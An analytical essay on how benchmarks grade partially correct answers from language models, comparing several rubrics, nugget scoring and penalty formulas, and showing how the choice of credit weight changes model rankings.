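An answer that covers no key points is incorrect. An answer that names Bernoulli's principle when the reference is the Magnus effect is also incorrect, even if it describes the rest of the experiment well.

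The order of the checks can change the score. The wrong-year answer about Versailles gives the right place, so a grader who counted key points first would find one of two and award half credit. A grader who looks for contradictions first would see that "1920" contradicts the reference answer and mark the answer incorrect. The date-only answer doesn't contradict the reference but covers only one of the two key points, so it is partially correct.

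Marking an answer incorrect if it contains any error saves the grader from having to decide which errors are serious, but it can be harsh. A long answer that covers every key point but gets one minor number wrong receives the same label as complete nonsense, and every additional claim is another chance to lose all credit. Kong and colleagues' rubric for biological questions is more forgiving, since it lets a partially correct answer contain a "noncentral imprecision".

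The wording of the second step is also inconsistent. Xu and colleagues tell the grader to count a key point as covered only if the meaning is "strictly identical", but later tell it not to be "too rigid". A grader following the first instruction would not count "June 1919" as covering the date, but one following the second might. Xu and colleagues also ask for caution in awarding half credit, without explaining what calls for it.

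#### Omission without contradiction

Ma, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *FINSKILLOPS*, made a similar distinction for a system that answers questions about US company filings. A partially correct answer omits essential points but contradicts nothing in the reference. An answer that directly contradicts the reference is incorrect, while refusals, empty replies and irrelevant replies get a separate label, "failure". These rules give the date-only and wrong-year answers the same labels as Xu and colleagues' procedure does.

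The two rubrics differ on claims that go beyond the reference. Ma and colleagues' grader, also Qwen3-Max, receives the reference answer and its key points but not all the evidence that the system retrieved from the filings. It therefore cannot check whether an additional claim is supported, and it is instructed to penalise only direct contradictions. Under this rubric, an answer that gives the right date and place but wrongly adds that the treaty took effect the same day would be fully correct. Xu and colleagues require the rest of the answer to be free of errors, so a grader who spotted the mistake would withhold full credit.

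Definitions of "partially correct" can also differ on vague answers. "Shortly after the First World War, in France" contradicts nothing, but it supplies neither the date nor the palace. Xu and colleagues would mark it incorrect because it covers no key points. It would count as partially correct under Ma and colleagues' written definition, which requires only that key points are missing and nothing is contradicted. Their prompt, however, also requires the answer to cover some of the key points.

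The choice of key points can strongly affect the grade, as one worked case shows. The question was whether Lotus Technology, a car company, still operates through a variable interest entity, an arrangement that gives control by contract rather than by share ownership. The system correctly answered that it doesn't and explained that a restructuring had ended the contracts. The grader matched two of five key points and labelled the answer partial because it didn't fully cover the remaining risks to dividends and cash transfers involving China.

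Those risks were not part of the question, so under the question-first principle they are background. A list of key points drawn from the reference answer can turn background into a requirement unless someone checks the list against the question.

In another case, the question was how export controls had affected the chipmaker NVIDIA's data-centre business in China in fiscal year 2025. The answer focused on restrictions and charges from later periods and missed that revenue had grown in fiscal 2025. The label was again "partial". A check for direct contradictions can miss this kind of error, because much of what the answer described did happen, just not in the year in question.

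### The same answer under different rubrics

When a rubric has no partial label, incomplete answers must go under another label. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave human graders only two labels, correct and incorrect, for answers to trivia questions. Under their rules, "December" is incorrect when the reference is "December 20". A correct answer may include extra information, as in "December 20, in Paris", provided that the information is not wrong and doesn't conflict with the rest of the answer. Wordiness doesn't affect the label, so a model may begin by thanking the user for the question.

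#### Two kinds of wrong detail level

*AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 expert-level factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis, does have a partial label. It covers answers that are "accurate and nearly complete but not at the correct level of detail". This can mean too little detail or too much, and the published examples are hard to reconcile:

| Reference | Candidate | Label |
|---|---|---|
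| 24.8, where the question asks for one decimal place | 25 | Partially correct |
| 1.5.0, a software version | 1.5 | Incorrect |
| 28, in millions of dollars | 28.1 million | Partially correct |
| 100 million | 100.2 million | Correct |
| NAS | "NAS, which stands for Network of Action Situations" | Correct |

"25" and "1.5" are both less precise than their references. There is a reasonable argument for treating them differently, since 25 is close to 24.8 as a quantity, whereas a version number either identifies the release or doesn't. The grading prompt does require version numbers and other identifiers to match exactly, but it also describes "1.5" as "correct but incomplete", which sounds more like a partial answer than an incorrect one.

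A grader could justifiably mark the "25" example from the paper's description of its labels as incorrect. The prompt keeps SimpleQA's rule on the last significant figure, and the answer fails that rule.

The examples of extra precision are harder to defend. Both 28.1 million and 100.2 million round to their references and add one decimal place, yet only 100.2 million gets full credit. The acronym answer is marked correct even though it includes an expansion that the reference lacks. A grader could therefore use this prompt to justify either label for a new answer with one extra detail.

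Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, reused the prompt to compare models accessed through chat websites with the same or similar models accessed through APIs. They describe a partial answer as one that "lacks sufficient detail", but the prompt they reproduce also gives that label to answers with more detail than the reference. This conflict did not affect their accuracy figures, because they counted partial answers as correct. *AA-Omniscience*, by contrast, gives partial answers no credit in its accuracy figure.

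#### Grading the Versailles answers

The next table applies the wording of four rubrics to the Versailles answers. To avoid the dispute about the room, we assume every grader has the note that makes the date and the palace required and the Hall of Mirrors optional. "If noticed" means the reference alone would not reveal the error.

| Candidate | Xu and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | *AA-Omniscience* | Thakur and colleagues |
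|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence, naming the signatories | Correct | Correct | Partial or correct | Correct |
| No room | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Date only | Partial | Partial | Partial or incorrect | Incorrect |
| June 1919, with the palace | Partial | Partial | Partial | Incorrect |
| False date of taking effect | Incorrect, if noticed | Correct | Partial or incorrect | Incorrect, if noticed |
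| Royal Chapel | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Wrong year | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "I don't know" | Incorrect | Failure | Not attempted | Incorrect |

Labels for both the date-only answer and "June 1919" differ between grading schemes mainly because Thakur and colleagues have no middle label. Their graders may agree with the others that an answer is incomplete and still have to mark it incorrect. The date-only answer is also hard to call "nearly complete", the wording in *AA-Omniscience*, because it omits half of what the question asked.

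The disagreement over the full sentence is about whether extra detail is a fault. *AA-Omniscience* has a rule against it, but a grader could follow the acronym example instead and mark the sentence correct. The false date of taking effect raises the question of whether the grader should judge claims that the reference doesn't cover. Ma and colleagues rule this out. Thakur and colleagues require it, so their result depends on what the grader knows. *AA-Omniscience* has no example of a correct answer with a false addition. Its rule on extra detail suggests marking such an answer "partial", but its definition of a partial answer requires accuracy.

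All four rubrics reject the Royal Chapel answer, even though the same answer without the room is fully correct. A model that is unsure of the room therefore does better to leave it out. That seems a good incentive, but rejecting the answer over an optional detail is a severe penalty.

Without the note, the answer that omits the room could get three different grades. Xu and colleagues' grader could treat the room as a key point and mark the answer partially correct. Thakur and colleagues' graders could call it underspecified, like "December", and mark it incorrect. *AA-Omniscience* would probably still mark it correct, because its prompt lets an answer leave out reference details that the question didn't ask for.

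### Should correct extra detail count against an answer?

There are good reasons to penalise additions. If extra claims aren't penalised, a model can pad its answer in the hope of hitting another key point. Ma and colleagues' rules don't penalise claims on matters that the reference doesn't cover. Padding also makes the reader search for the answer, and each additional claim may be false in a way that the grader can't detect.

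Graders should be especially wary of answers that are more precise than the reference. If the reference is 28 million, a grader can't tell whether the true figure is 28.1 million or 28.3 million, since both round to 28 million. Withholding full credit from "28.1 million" is one way to avoid endorsing an unchecked digit, though the same reasoning would apply to "100.2 million".

Sometimes the model has also ignored an instruction. In *AA-Omniscience*, models must give just the answer, with no explanation, so adding a paragraph of background breaks that instruction.

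However, an answer with correct extra detail is still right and tells the person who asked what they wanted to know. The penalty also depends on how much detail the question's writer happened to put in the reference. If the Versailles reference were "28 June 1919, Palace of Versailles", an answer that added the Hall of Mirrors could lose credit for containing more detail than the reference. The same answer is a perfect match for the existing reference, which includes the Hall of Mirrors.

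Yotkova and colleagues' data show how many answers the choice can affect. They gave 1,000 questions to three models, all older than the current generation, and told them to be concise and avoid elaboration. People then sorted the answers into the eight classes. In the table below, "correct" combines the exact, equivalent and alternative-correct classes, and "wrong" combines the invalid and contradictory ones.

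| Model | Correct | Correct with true additions | Partial | Correct with false additions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 614 | 213 | 37 | 6 | 129 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 418 | 114 | 251 | 7 | 209 |
| Qwen3-8B | 586 | 225 | 73 | 16 | 99 |

If true additions to the reference answer don't affect the score, 83% of GPT-4o's answers are fully correct and 4% are partially correct. If they make an answer only partially correct, the figures are 61% and 25%. Scoring the same answers by the second rule lowers the fully correct share by 21 percentage points for GPT-4o, 11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 23 for Qwen3-8B.

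In correct answers with added detail, true additions outnumbered false ones by at least 14 to 1 for every model. Penalizing all extra detail would therefore mostly penalize accurate answers. The ratio could be lower on harder questions, where models are less reliable about the surrounding facts, and the people who sorted the answers may have missed some false additions.

Narrower rules can prevent most of the abuses. Requiring the model to commit to one answer rules out lists of guesses. *AA-Omniscience* gives an example in which a model admits that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reference answer is Carl Ginet, and the label is "not attempted". If precision matters, the question can specify it, as the one with the answer 24.8 did. A test builder who cares about length can measure it separately.

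On balance, correct extra detail should not lower the label unless it breaks a limit set in the question. False additions are more serious, but a grader can penalise them reliably only if it can check them. A test builder who wants to penalise them should give the grader the source text or a search tool, or accept that it will miss some.

Combining omissions and additions under one label also makes the result hard to interpret. If 25% of a model's answers are partially correct, the model might often leave out something essential, or it might just add unneeded detail. Graders can avoid this ambiguity by recording omissions and additions separately, as Bulian and colleagues' raters did. For the date-only answer, they would record "missing: place; added: nothing", and for the full sentence, "missing: nothing; added: signatories, true". The test builder can then apply any of these rubrics without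 having the answers graded again.

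## How much should a partially correct answer be worth?

Half credit spaces the three labels evenly, so improving an answer from incorrect to partially correct adds as much to the score as improving one from partially correct to fully correct. A model whose answers are all partially correct ties with one that is fully correct on half the questions and wrong on the rest, although people might have good reasons to prefer one of them.

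This assumption is easier to judge as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Suppose the person who asked a question can either have a partially correct answer for certain or take a gamble that gives a fully correct answer with probability w and an incorrect one otherwise. The right weight for a partially correct answer is the w at which that person has no preference between the two options. Half credit is right for someone who has no preference when the gamble is equally likely to give a fully correct or an incorrect answer.

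### Two cities, and a drug without a dose

If a question asks for three cities in Europe and the answer is "Paris and Rome", someone writing a list can use both names and needs only one more. Most people would probably prefer that answer to a coin toss between three right cities and three wrong ones. If so, it is worth more than 0.5 to them, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0. Simply counting the correct cities would give it two-thirds.

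Suppose a nurse asks which drug to give a patient and at what dose, and the answer names the right drug but no dose. If the nurse can look up the dose in a reference book, the answer may be worth most of what a complete one would be. Otherwise the nurse can't act on it, so it is worth nothing, and it is worse than no answer if the nurse guesses the dose.

In the gamble, losing the coin toss means getting an incorrect answer, which could be the wrong drug. A sensible nurse would take the name without the dose over that risk, so by this reasoning the incomplete answer deserves more than half credit, even though it may be no more useful than "I don't know". Three-label scoring usually gives zero both to an answer that is merely useless and to one that is dangerous, so no single w between 0 and 1 can reflect both that the incomplete answer is about as useful as no answer and that it is much better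 than the wrong drug.

A modest argument for half credit applies when a test builder doesn't know how useful the partial answers are. If the right weight is between 0 and 1, using 0.5 puts the score off by at most half the share of partially correct answers, or 10 percentage points for a model with 20% partial answers. The argument fails for harmful partial answers, because their right weight is below 0.

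### No credit for partial answers

Some test builders record partial answers but give them no credit. In *SLEUTHBENCH*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted statistical patterns in data tables and asked models to find them. They label each answer correct, partial or incorrect, but their accuracy figure counts only correct answers, so w is 0. An answer is partial if it has a correct component but doesn't fully answer the question, for example if it gives only one column of a requested pair, or the right column with a value outside the 5% tolerance.

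These partial answers aren't equally useful. One question asks which two columns have the strongest joint effect on an outcome. Naming only one of them doesn't identify the effect, because an analyst would still have to test that column with each of the others. Another asks which column has a relationship with the outcome that rises and then falls, and where the peak is. Naming only the column is more useful here, because an analyst can plot it against the outcome and look for the peak. A score of zero seems about right for the first partial answer but harsh for the second.

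The amount of credit given for a partial answer has little effect on the overall result because partial answers were rare. When six models worked with only a Python tool, they gave 543 correct and 55 partial answers to 840 questions. Half credit would raise their combined accuracy from 64.6% to 67.9%. It would also break one tie between models that had an additional tool supplying precomputed statistics. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each answered 115 of 140 questions correctly with that tool, but Fable 5 would move ahead because it had one more partial answer.

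### Charging for errors

The Omniscience Index, the headline score in *AA-Omniscience*, separates wrong answers from missing ones:

OI = 100 (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of questions on which the model abstained. A correct answer adds a point and an incorrect one subtracts a point. Partially correct answers and abstentions score zero but still count in the total. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers scores 0.

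For 100 questions with 60 correct answers, 20 partial answers, 10 errors and 10 abstentions, the index is 50. This looks stricter than half credit because partial answers earn nothing. But the labels are still equally spaced, at −1, 0 and 1. Writing N for the total number of questions, a little algebra gives

(c + 0.5p + 0.5a) / N = (1 + OI/100) / 2

The left side is a half-credit score in which "I don't know" also earns half a point, and in the example it is 75%. The Omniscience Index therefore ranks models in the same order as this score. It differs from ordinary half credit only in how it treats abstentions.

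That difference can decide which model comes first. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, the index is called "Net Score". Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which implies that about 22% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54. Its published figures imply that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and gets about 5% wrong.

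One weakness is that a model can score 0 by refusing every question. That score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original study, ahead of many that answered many questions correctly. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. A model that gave only partially correct answers would also score 0, even though users would learn something from them.

#### A weight nobody chose

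Artificial Analysis uses a different combination in its general Intelligence Index. Accuracy on the Omniscience questions contributes 10% of that index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of errors among all answers that aren't fully correct:

H = i / (p + i + a)

Neither component gives explicit credit for a partial answer, but the combined figure still gives it some. Changing a wrong answer to a partial one lowers the hallucination rate. Changing a partial answer to a correct one raises accuracy, but it also raises the hallucination rate by removing an answer from the denominator of H. For a model with 60% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate, the first change raises the combined figure twice as much as the second, so a partial answer gets two-thirds of the credit for a correct one. This weight would be different for a model with other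 rates, which suggests that it is a side effect of the formula rather than a judgement about how useful partial answers are.

#### Contradictions that cost more than omissions

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies partial credit to small pieces of an answer. It introduces GAMUT, a test of 1,813 questions about photographs, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. A good reply runs to several paragraphs. A language model grades each reply against about 15 short checks and gives one of four verdicts on each check.

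A check that the answer meets scores 1, and one that it misses scores 0. A partly met check scores λ, a number between 0 and 1, and a contradicted one scores μ, a negative number. Naming the right genus of a plant but not the species would earn λ. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of met, partly met, missing and contradicted checks, the score for a group of checks is

s = (M + λP + μC) / (M + P + S + |μ|C)

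Chen and colleagues set λ at 0.5 and μ at −2. Because μ appears in the denominator too, a contradiction takes away two points and also counts as two checks. The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose an answer meets four checks out of five. Its score then depends on the fifth as follows:

| Fifth check | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 5 / 5 | 1.00 |
| Partly met | 4.5 / 5 | 0.90 |
| Missing | 4 / 5 | 0.80 |
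| Contradicted | (4 − 2) / (4 + 2) | 0.33 |

The steps from missing to partly met and from partly met to met are still equal, but the drop for a contradiction is almost five times as large as either step. Chen and colleagues want a cautious answer to outrank a confident but wrong one. That is a good reason for a penalty, but they don't explain why the penalty should be 2 or why λ should be 0.5.

The penalty changes which of two models leads in their results. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 52.1% of all checks and contradicted 5.9%, while Claude Opus 4.8 met 45.3% and contradicted 2.6%. If the checks were pooled and contradictions scored zero, Gemini would lead by about 58% to 52%. With the penalty, Claude leads by about 46% to 43%. The published scores, which also give more weight to important checks, put Claude ahead by 53.1% to 51.8%.

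### When does a guess pay?

A scoring rule also determines when it pays to guess. Suppose a model can safely say that the signing of the Treaty of Versailles took place at the palace in June 1919, which would earn partial credit. It could also guess the day. Let q be the chance that the guess is right, and let k be the number of points an error costs. If a wrong guess makes the whole answer incorrect, the guess has an expected score of

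q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−k) = q − k(1 − q)

The safe answer earns w. Guessing is better on average when q − k(1 − q) > w, which rearranges to

q > (w + k) / (1 + k)

The condition is q > w when errors carry no penalty (k = 0) and q > (1 + w)/2 when an error carries a one-point penalty (k = 1).

| Scoring rule | Partial credit (w) | Cost of an error (k) | Guess if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
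| Strict accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half credit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Omniscience Index | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Half credit with a one-point penalty | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

If a model knows only that the correct date is in June, a randomly chosen day has a 1 in 30 chance of being right. Under strict accuracy, that guess still scores better on average than answering "June", which earns nothing. If "June" earns half credit, naming a day scores better on average only when the model is more than 50% sure of it. If a wrong answer also loses a point, as on the scale of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 used in the question-answering test CRAG, the model needs to be more than 75% sure.

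Guessing requires still more confidence under GAMUT. In the example with five checks, the safe answer scores 0.90, a successful guess 1.00 and a contradiction 0.33, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of success exceeds 85%.

These thresholds assume that a failed guess loses the partial credit, which isn't always true. Jia and colleagues label an answer partial if it names the right column but gives the wrong value. A model that has identified the column can therefore guess the value without losing the partial credit, however much that credit is worth. The same is true of a list if the grader gives credit for two correct cities and ignores a wrong third one. Half credit discourages guessing only when the rubric also scores a wrong detail lower than a missing one.

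The derivation also assumes that the safe answer is certain to get the partial label, but graders sometimes mark a vague answer incorrect. In the grading examples in *AA-Omniscience*, for instance, "1.5" is incorrect when the software version is 1.5.0. Under the Omniscience Index, an incorrect answer loses a point, and a partially correct one scores no more than "I don't know". A model that knows only part of an answer therefore does best to say "I don't know", and the user doesn't get the part it knew. Even a small positive weight for partial answers would give the model some reason to share them.

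This incentive can affect a model's answers even if the model doesn't calculate probabilities first. It takes effect if developers train the model to raise its score, or choose between versions by comparing scores. A prompt can also convey the rule. The *AA-Omniscience* prompt tells models to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

### Adding up the parts

If every partially correct answer earns half a point, an answer with one of five required facts gets the same credit as an answer with four. An alternative is to score each fact separately and add up the results, so that "Paris and Rome" earns two-thirds of a point when the reference answer lists three cities.

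The TREC workshops use this approach for long answers. Their 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tested systems that search a collection of documents and use what they find to write an answer of up to 400 words. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) describes how a grader compares each answer with a list of nuggets, single facts that a good answer should contain. A nugget is "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential.

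Nugget scoring dates from 2003, when TREC defined a nugget as a fact that an assessor could mark as present or absent. The 2024 track added a middle label for partial support. A nugget scores 1 if the answer fully supports it, 0.5 if the answer partially supports it and 0 if the answer doesn't support it.

Suppose the question is what the Treaty of Versailles required of Germany, and a model replies: "Germany had to accept responsibility for the war, hand over territory in the west, reduce its army and give up its overseas colonies." A short list of five nuggets might produce these labels:

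| Nugget | Importance | Support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept responsibility for the war | Vital | Full | 1 |
| Pay reparations | Vital | None | 0 |
| Return Alsace-Lorraine to France | Vital | Partial | 0.5 |
| Limit the army to 100,000 men | Okay | Partial | 0.5 |
| Give up overseas colonies | Okay | Full | 1 |

The first report on the track defines six ways to combine such scores. A test builder can count only the vital nuggets, count all nuggets equally, or count all of them with half weight for the "okay" ones:

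W = (sum of vital scores + 0.5 × sum of okay scores) / (number of vital nuggets + 0.5 × number of okay nuggets)

Each of these has a strict version, which gives partially supported nuggets zero instead of 0.5.

| Nuggets counted | Half credit | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Vital only | 1.5 / 3 = 50% | 1 / 3 = 33% |
| All, equally | 3 / 5 = 60% | 2 / 5 = 40% |
| All, with "okay" at half weight | 2.25 / 4 = 56% | 1.5 / 4 = 38% |

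The same labels can give scores from 33% to 60%. Scoring the parts replaces one arbitrary weight with several smaller decisions about which facts belong on the list, which of them are vital, and how much partial support should count. Those decisions are at least easier to inspect, so someone who thinks the army limit is vital can mark it as vital and recalculate.

#### Lists without a fixed answer

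A list of required facts doesn't suit the question about three European cities, since "Oslo, Vienna and Prague" is as good as "Paris, Rome and Madrid". Chen and colleagues deal with such questions by setting a threshold. If a question asks which dishes use an ingredient and the rubric lists seven, one important check might be whether the answer names at least two of them. Each dish then has its own, less important check, so an answer that names more than two earns a little extra.

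They sort all checks into three groups, which count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the score. The first group contains what a correct answer must include, so an answer that satisfies every check in that group and no others earns 60%, which they regard as roughly a pass. Fixed group weights also prevent a long list of background facts from outweighing a few essential ones. With the average number of checks in each group, one essential check is worth about three and a half times as much as one background check.

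#### Parts that are useless alone

Adding up parts works for the cities because each name has some value without the others, but it doesn't work for the drug. If the name and the dose are two vital nuggets, the name alone earns 50%, the same as if every partially correct answer earned half credit.

When the parts of an answer are useful only together, multiplying their scores is the better rule. If each part scores 1 when present and 0 when absent, the product is 1 only for a complete answer. Artificial Analysis gives credit on GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, only to answers that pass every criterion. Vietnam's marking scheme for exam questions with several parts gives some credit for incomplete answers, but each further correct part adds more than the one before.

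A test can also combine the two approaches. In AutomationBench-AA, models carry out office tasks in simulated business software. A model's score on each task is the percentage of objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks any rule about what it must leave alone. A similar rule for the nurse's question could give some credit for the name without a dose and none for any answer with a wrong dose.

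### Strict scoring in the TREC tracks

The 2024 track had a middle label, but its primary measure, the strict score over vital nuggets, gave that label no credit. This score is 33% in the Versailles example. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) write in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that they kept the measure for the 2025 track because it was found in the 2024 track to be best suited to evaluating answers.

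The 2024 results offer only limited support for that. The first report names the primary measure without giving a reason. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025), the full analysis, also gives none and reports only strict scores, so it can't show that strict scoring works better than half credit. It does compare vital nuggets with all nuggets, by checking how closely a fully automatic evaluation reproduced the ranking of systems from human grading. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the vital-only score reached 0.887 on one set of topics and 0.727 on another, slightly below the 0.901 and 0.758 for all nuggets.

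A plausible reason for strict scoring is that it stays close to the original idea of a nugget as a fact that is either there or not. Another might be that graders disagree about what "partially supported" means. In the 2024 data, people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the same answers against the same nuggets, and GPT-4o used the middle label three to five times as often. The last column below adds half credit to the published shares:

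| Nuggets | Grader | Fully supported | Partially supported | Average with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted by GPT-4o, edited by people | People | 35.6% | 6.6% | 38.9% |
| Drafted by GPT-4o, edited by people | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 36.6% |
| Written by people | People | 33.6% | 3.5% | 35.4% |
| Written by people | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 33.4% |

This disagreement is a poor argument for strict scoring, because the average scores from people and GPT-4o differ by 8 or 9 percentage points under strict scoring but by only about 2 with half credit. GPT-4o often chose "partially supported" where people chose "fully supported", and half credit reduces the effect of that choice. However, closer averages don't guarantee closer rankings, which matter more in a competition.

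One answer from the track, about African rulers' part in the slave trade, said that the rulers received gold, guns and other European goods. GPT-4o judged that the answer partially supported a nugget about exchanging captives for firearms, while a human assessor judged that it fully supported a nearly identical one. The choice of nugget list affected the score more than this disagreement did. On GPT-4o's own list, the answer fully supported four of nine vital nuggets, for a strict score of 44%, or 61% with half credit for partial support. On the list that the assessor had edited, it fully supported one of six vital nuggets and partially supported none, so it scored 17% either way.

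In 2025, by contrast, automatic labels gave higher scores than human ones. Assessors and GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, graded the same 20 sets of answers to 22 long questions, using the same nuggets, which people had edited. All 20 sets scored higher with GPT-4.1, and the average strict vital score was about 34%, compared with about 25% from the assessors. The rankings still agreed well, although the top two systems changed places. Upadhyay and colleagues found the closest agreement on this measure when they automated only the labelling, and the weakest when a model also judged which documents were relevant and wrote the nuggets. A strict score can therefore be useful for comparing systems under one grader, but 34% from GPT-4.1 isn't better than 30% from a person.

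The 2025 track also reported a more forgiving measure built from the same strict labels. Each long question breaks down into simpler topics, and an answer covers a topic if it fully supports at least one of that topic's nuggets. Partial support still gets no credit. Under human grading, the system with the highest strict vital score, 39%, covered 70% of the topics.

The same track does give half credit when scoring citations. Graders check whether the document cited for each sentence supports it, and partial support earns 0.5 points. If an answer has three sentences, one with full support, one with partial support and one with no citation, it earns 1.5 points. Dividing by the two citations gives a precision of 75%, and dividing by the three sentences gives a recall of 50%. The same evaluation therefore gives half a point to a citation that partially supports its sentence, but nothing to an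 answer that only partially contains a required fact.

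## When does half credit change which model ranks higher?

Half credit can reverse the order of two models only if the one with fewer fully correct answers has enough extra partially correct ones to make up the difference. Suppose model A leads on strict accuracy, so f_A is greater than f_B. Setting the two models' weighted accuracies, f + wp, equal and solving for w gives the crossing weight:

w* = (f_A − f_B) / (p_B − p_A)

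The numerator is A's lead in fully correct answers, and the denominator is B's lead in partially correct ones. If A's answers are 60% fully and 10% partially correct, and B's are 56% and 22%, then w* is 4/12, or 0.33. B overtakes A above that weight, so with half credit B leads by 67% to 65%. In general, B ranks higher at half credit if its lead in partially correct answers is more than twice A's lead in fully correct ones.

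### When no weight can change the order

The formula can also give a weight that no test would use. If B has fewer partial answers as well as fewer fully correct ones, w* is negative. If B has more partial answers, but its lead there is smaller than A's lead in fully correct answers, w* is above 1. When the two models have equal shares of partial answers, there is no crossing weight, and A's lead is the same at every w.

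Rewriting weighted accuracy makes these cases easier to spot:

S(w) = (1 − w) × strict accuracy + w × lenient accuracy

Weighted accuracy is thus an average of strict and lenient accuracy, and w sets the balance between them. A model that is ahead on both stays ahead at every weight from 0 to 1. If one model leads on strict accuracy and the other on lenient accuracy, their order reverses at some weight between 0 and 1. Kong and colleagues compared two biology systems, Dingent and a simpler program. The simpler program led on both measures, so no weight could have put Dingent first.

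This guarantee holds only while the labels stay the same. In Yotkova and colleagues' data, GPT-4o had more fully correct answers than Qwen3-8B, whether or not answers with true additions could still count as fully correct. If true additions don't affect the label and false ones make an answer incorrect, the crossing weight is 0.44 and half credit puts Qwen3-8B ahead, 84.8% to 84.6%. If true additions make an answer only partially correct, the crossing weight is 0.58 and GPT-4o stays ahead, 73.9% to 73.5%. The gaps are tiny, but changing the rule about extra detail moves the crossing weight across 0.5 and reverses the half-credit ranking.

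### Five assistants and one reversal

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested systems that look up information before they answer. In mid-2024, the researchers asked five commercial assistants 1,335 questions, and people labelled each answer perfect, acceptable, missing or incorrect. The products have changed since then, so the results are useful here to show how the scoring arithmetic works rather than how the products rank today.

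"Acceptable" is a little broader than "partially correct". The paper's main definition covers useful answers with minor errors, but the instructions to graders also include answers that are "accurate but not complete". The published shares combine both kinds of answer. The last two columns below leave out the penalty that the test normally applies to incorrect answers.

| System | Perfect (strict) | Acceptable | Incorrect | Half credit | Lenient |
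|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 62.6% | 11.7% | 17.9% | 68.5% | 74.3% |
| Gemini Advanced | 60.8% | 10.1% | 16.6% | 65.9% | 70.9% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8% | 13.3% | 25.0% | 66.5% | 73.1% |
| Perplexity.ai | 55.8% | 8.8% | 25.3% | 60.2% | 64.6% |
| Meta SG | 52.5% | 9.7% | 16.0% | 57.4% | 62.2% |

Gemini Advanced leads ChatGPT Plus by 1.0 point on perfect answers but trails it by 3.2 points on acceptable ones. The two tie when an acceptable answer earns 1.0/3.2, or 0.31, of the credit for a perfect one, so half credit puts ChatGPT Plus ahead. The other nine pairs keep the same order at every weight from 0 to 1. For example, ChatGPT Plus also has more acceptable answers than Copilot Pro, but the two would tie only if an acceptable answer earned 1.75 times the credit of a perfect one.

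#### Adding the penalty

Yang and colleagues actually subtract a point for each incorrect answer. If an error costs k points and i is the share of incorrect answers, f − ki takes the place of f in the crossing weight:

w* = [(f_A − k i_A) − (f_B − k i_B)] / (p_B − p_A)

With k = 1, Gemini Advanced beats ChatGPT Plus at every weight because ChatGPT Plus gave many more incorrect answers. At half credit with no penalty, ChatGPT Plus leads by 0.6 points, but its error rate is 8.4 points higher, so any penalty above about 0.07 points per error puts Gemini Advanced back ahead.

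The penalty also creates a new crossing, between ChatGPT Plus and Meta SG, an assistant designed for smart glasses:

| System | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | 34.8 | 41.5 | 48.1 |
| Meta SG | 36.5 | 41.4 | 46.2 |

ChatGPT Plus and Meta SG tie when an acceptable answer earns 1.7/3.6, or 0.47, credit, so half credit puts ChatGPT Plus ahead by a tenth of a point. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 1.02 would put Meta SG back in front. Meta SG gave no answer to 21.8% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for ChatGPT Plus. Someone choosing between them has to decide how bad a wrong answer is, and the credit given to acceptable answers doesn't help much with that.

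The mix of questions also affects which models change places. Yang and colleagues also weighted the results by how often real users ask each type of question. In these weighted results, without the penalty, Gemini Advanced leads ChatGPT Plus however much credit partially correct answers get. Perplexity.ai has more perfect answers than ChatGPT Plus and leads it when that credit is below 0.37, but ChatGPT Plus leads above 0.37, including at half credit. With the one-point penalty, no two models change places.

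#### Changing the weight partway through

The automatic grader for the same test gives acceptable answers the same credit as perfect ones, which is equivalent to setting w to 1. In the competition built on the test, the organisers used automatic grading in the first stage and to choose the finalists, then had humans grade the finalists' answers. A team could therefore reach the final with acceptable answers that earned full credit, then receive only half credit for them from the human graders. *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for the successor test, *CRAG-MM* (2025), where only the human evaluation uses the half-point label.

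### Narrower gaps at the top

Weaker models often have more partial answers, so half credit can shrink a lead without reversing it. In *QUARCH*, Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on computer architecture, the design of processors, memory and the connections between them. Their language model grader can label an answer partially correct, but their main scores count such answers as incorrect. They argue that partial answers are less useful in a field that often needs precise ones. The label also makes the grader less likely to mark a nearly correct answer as correct.

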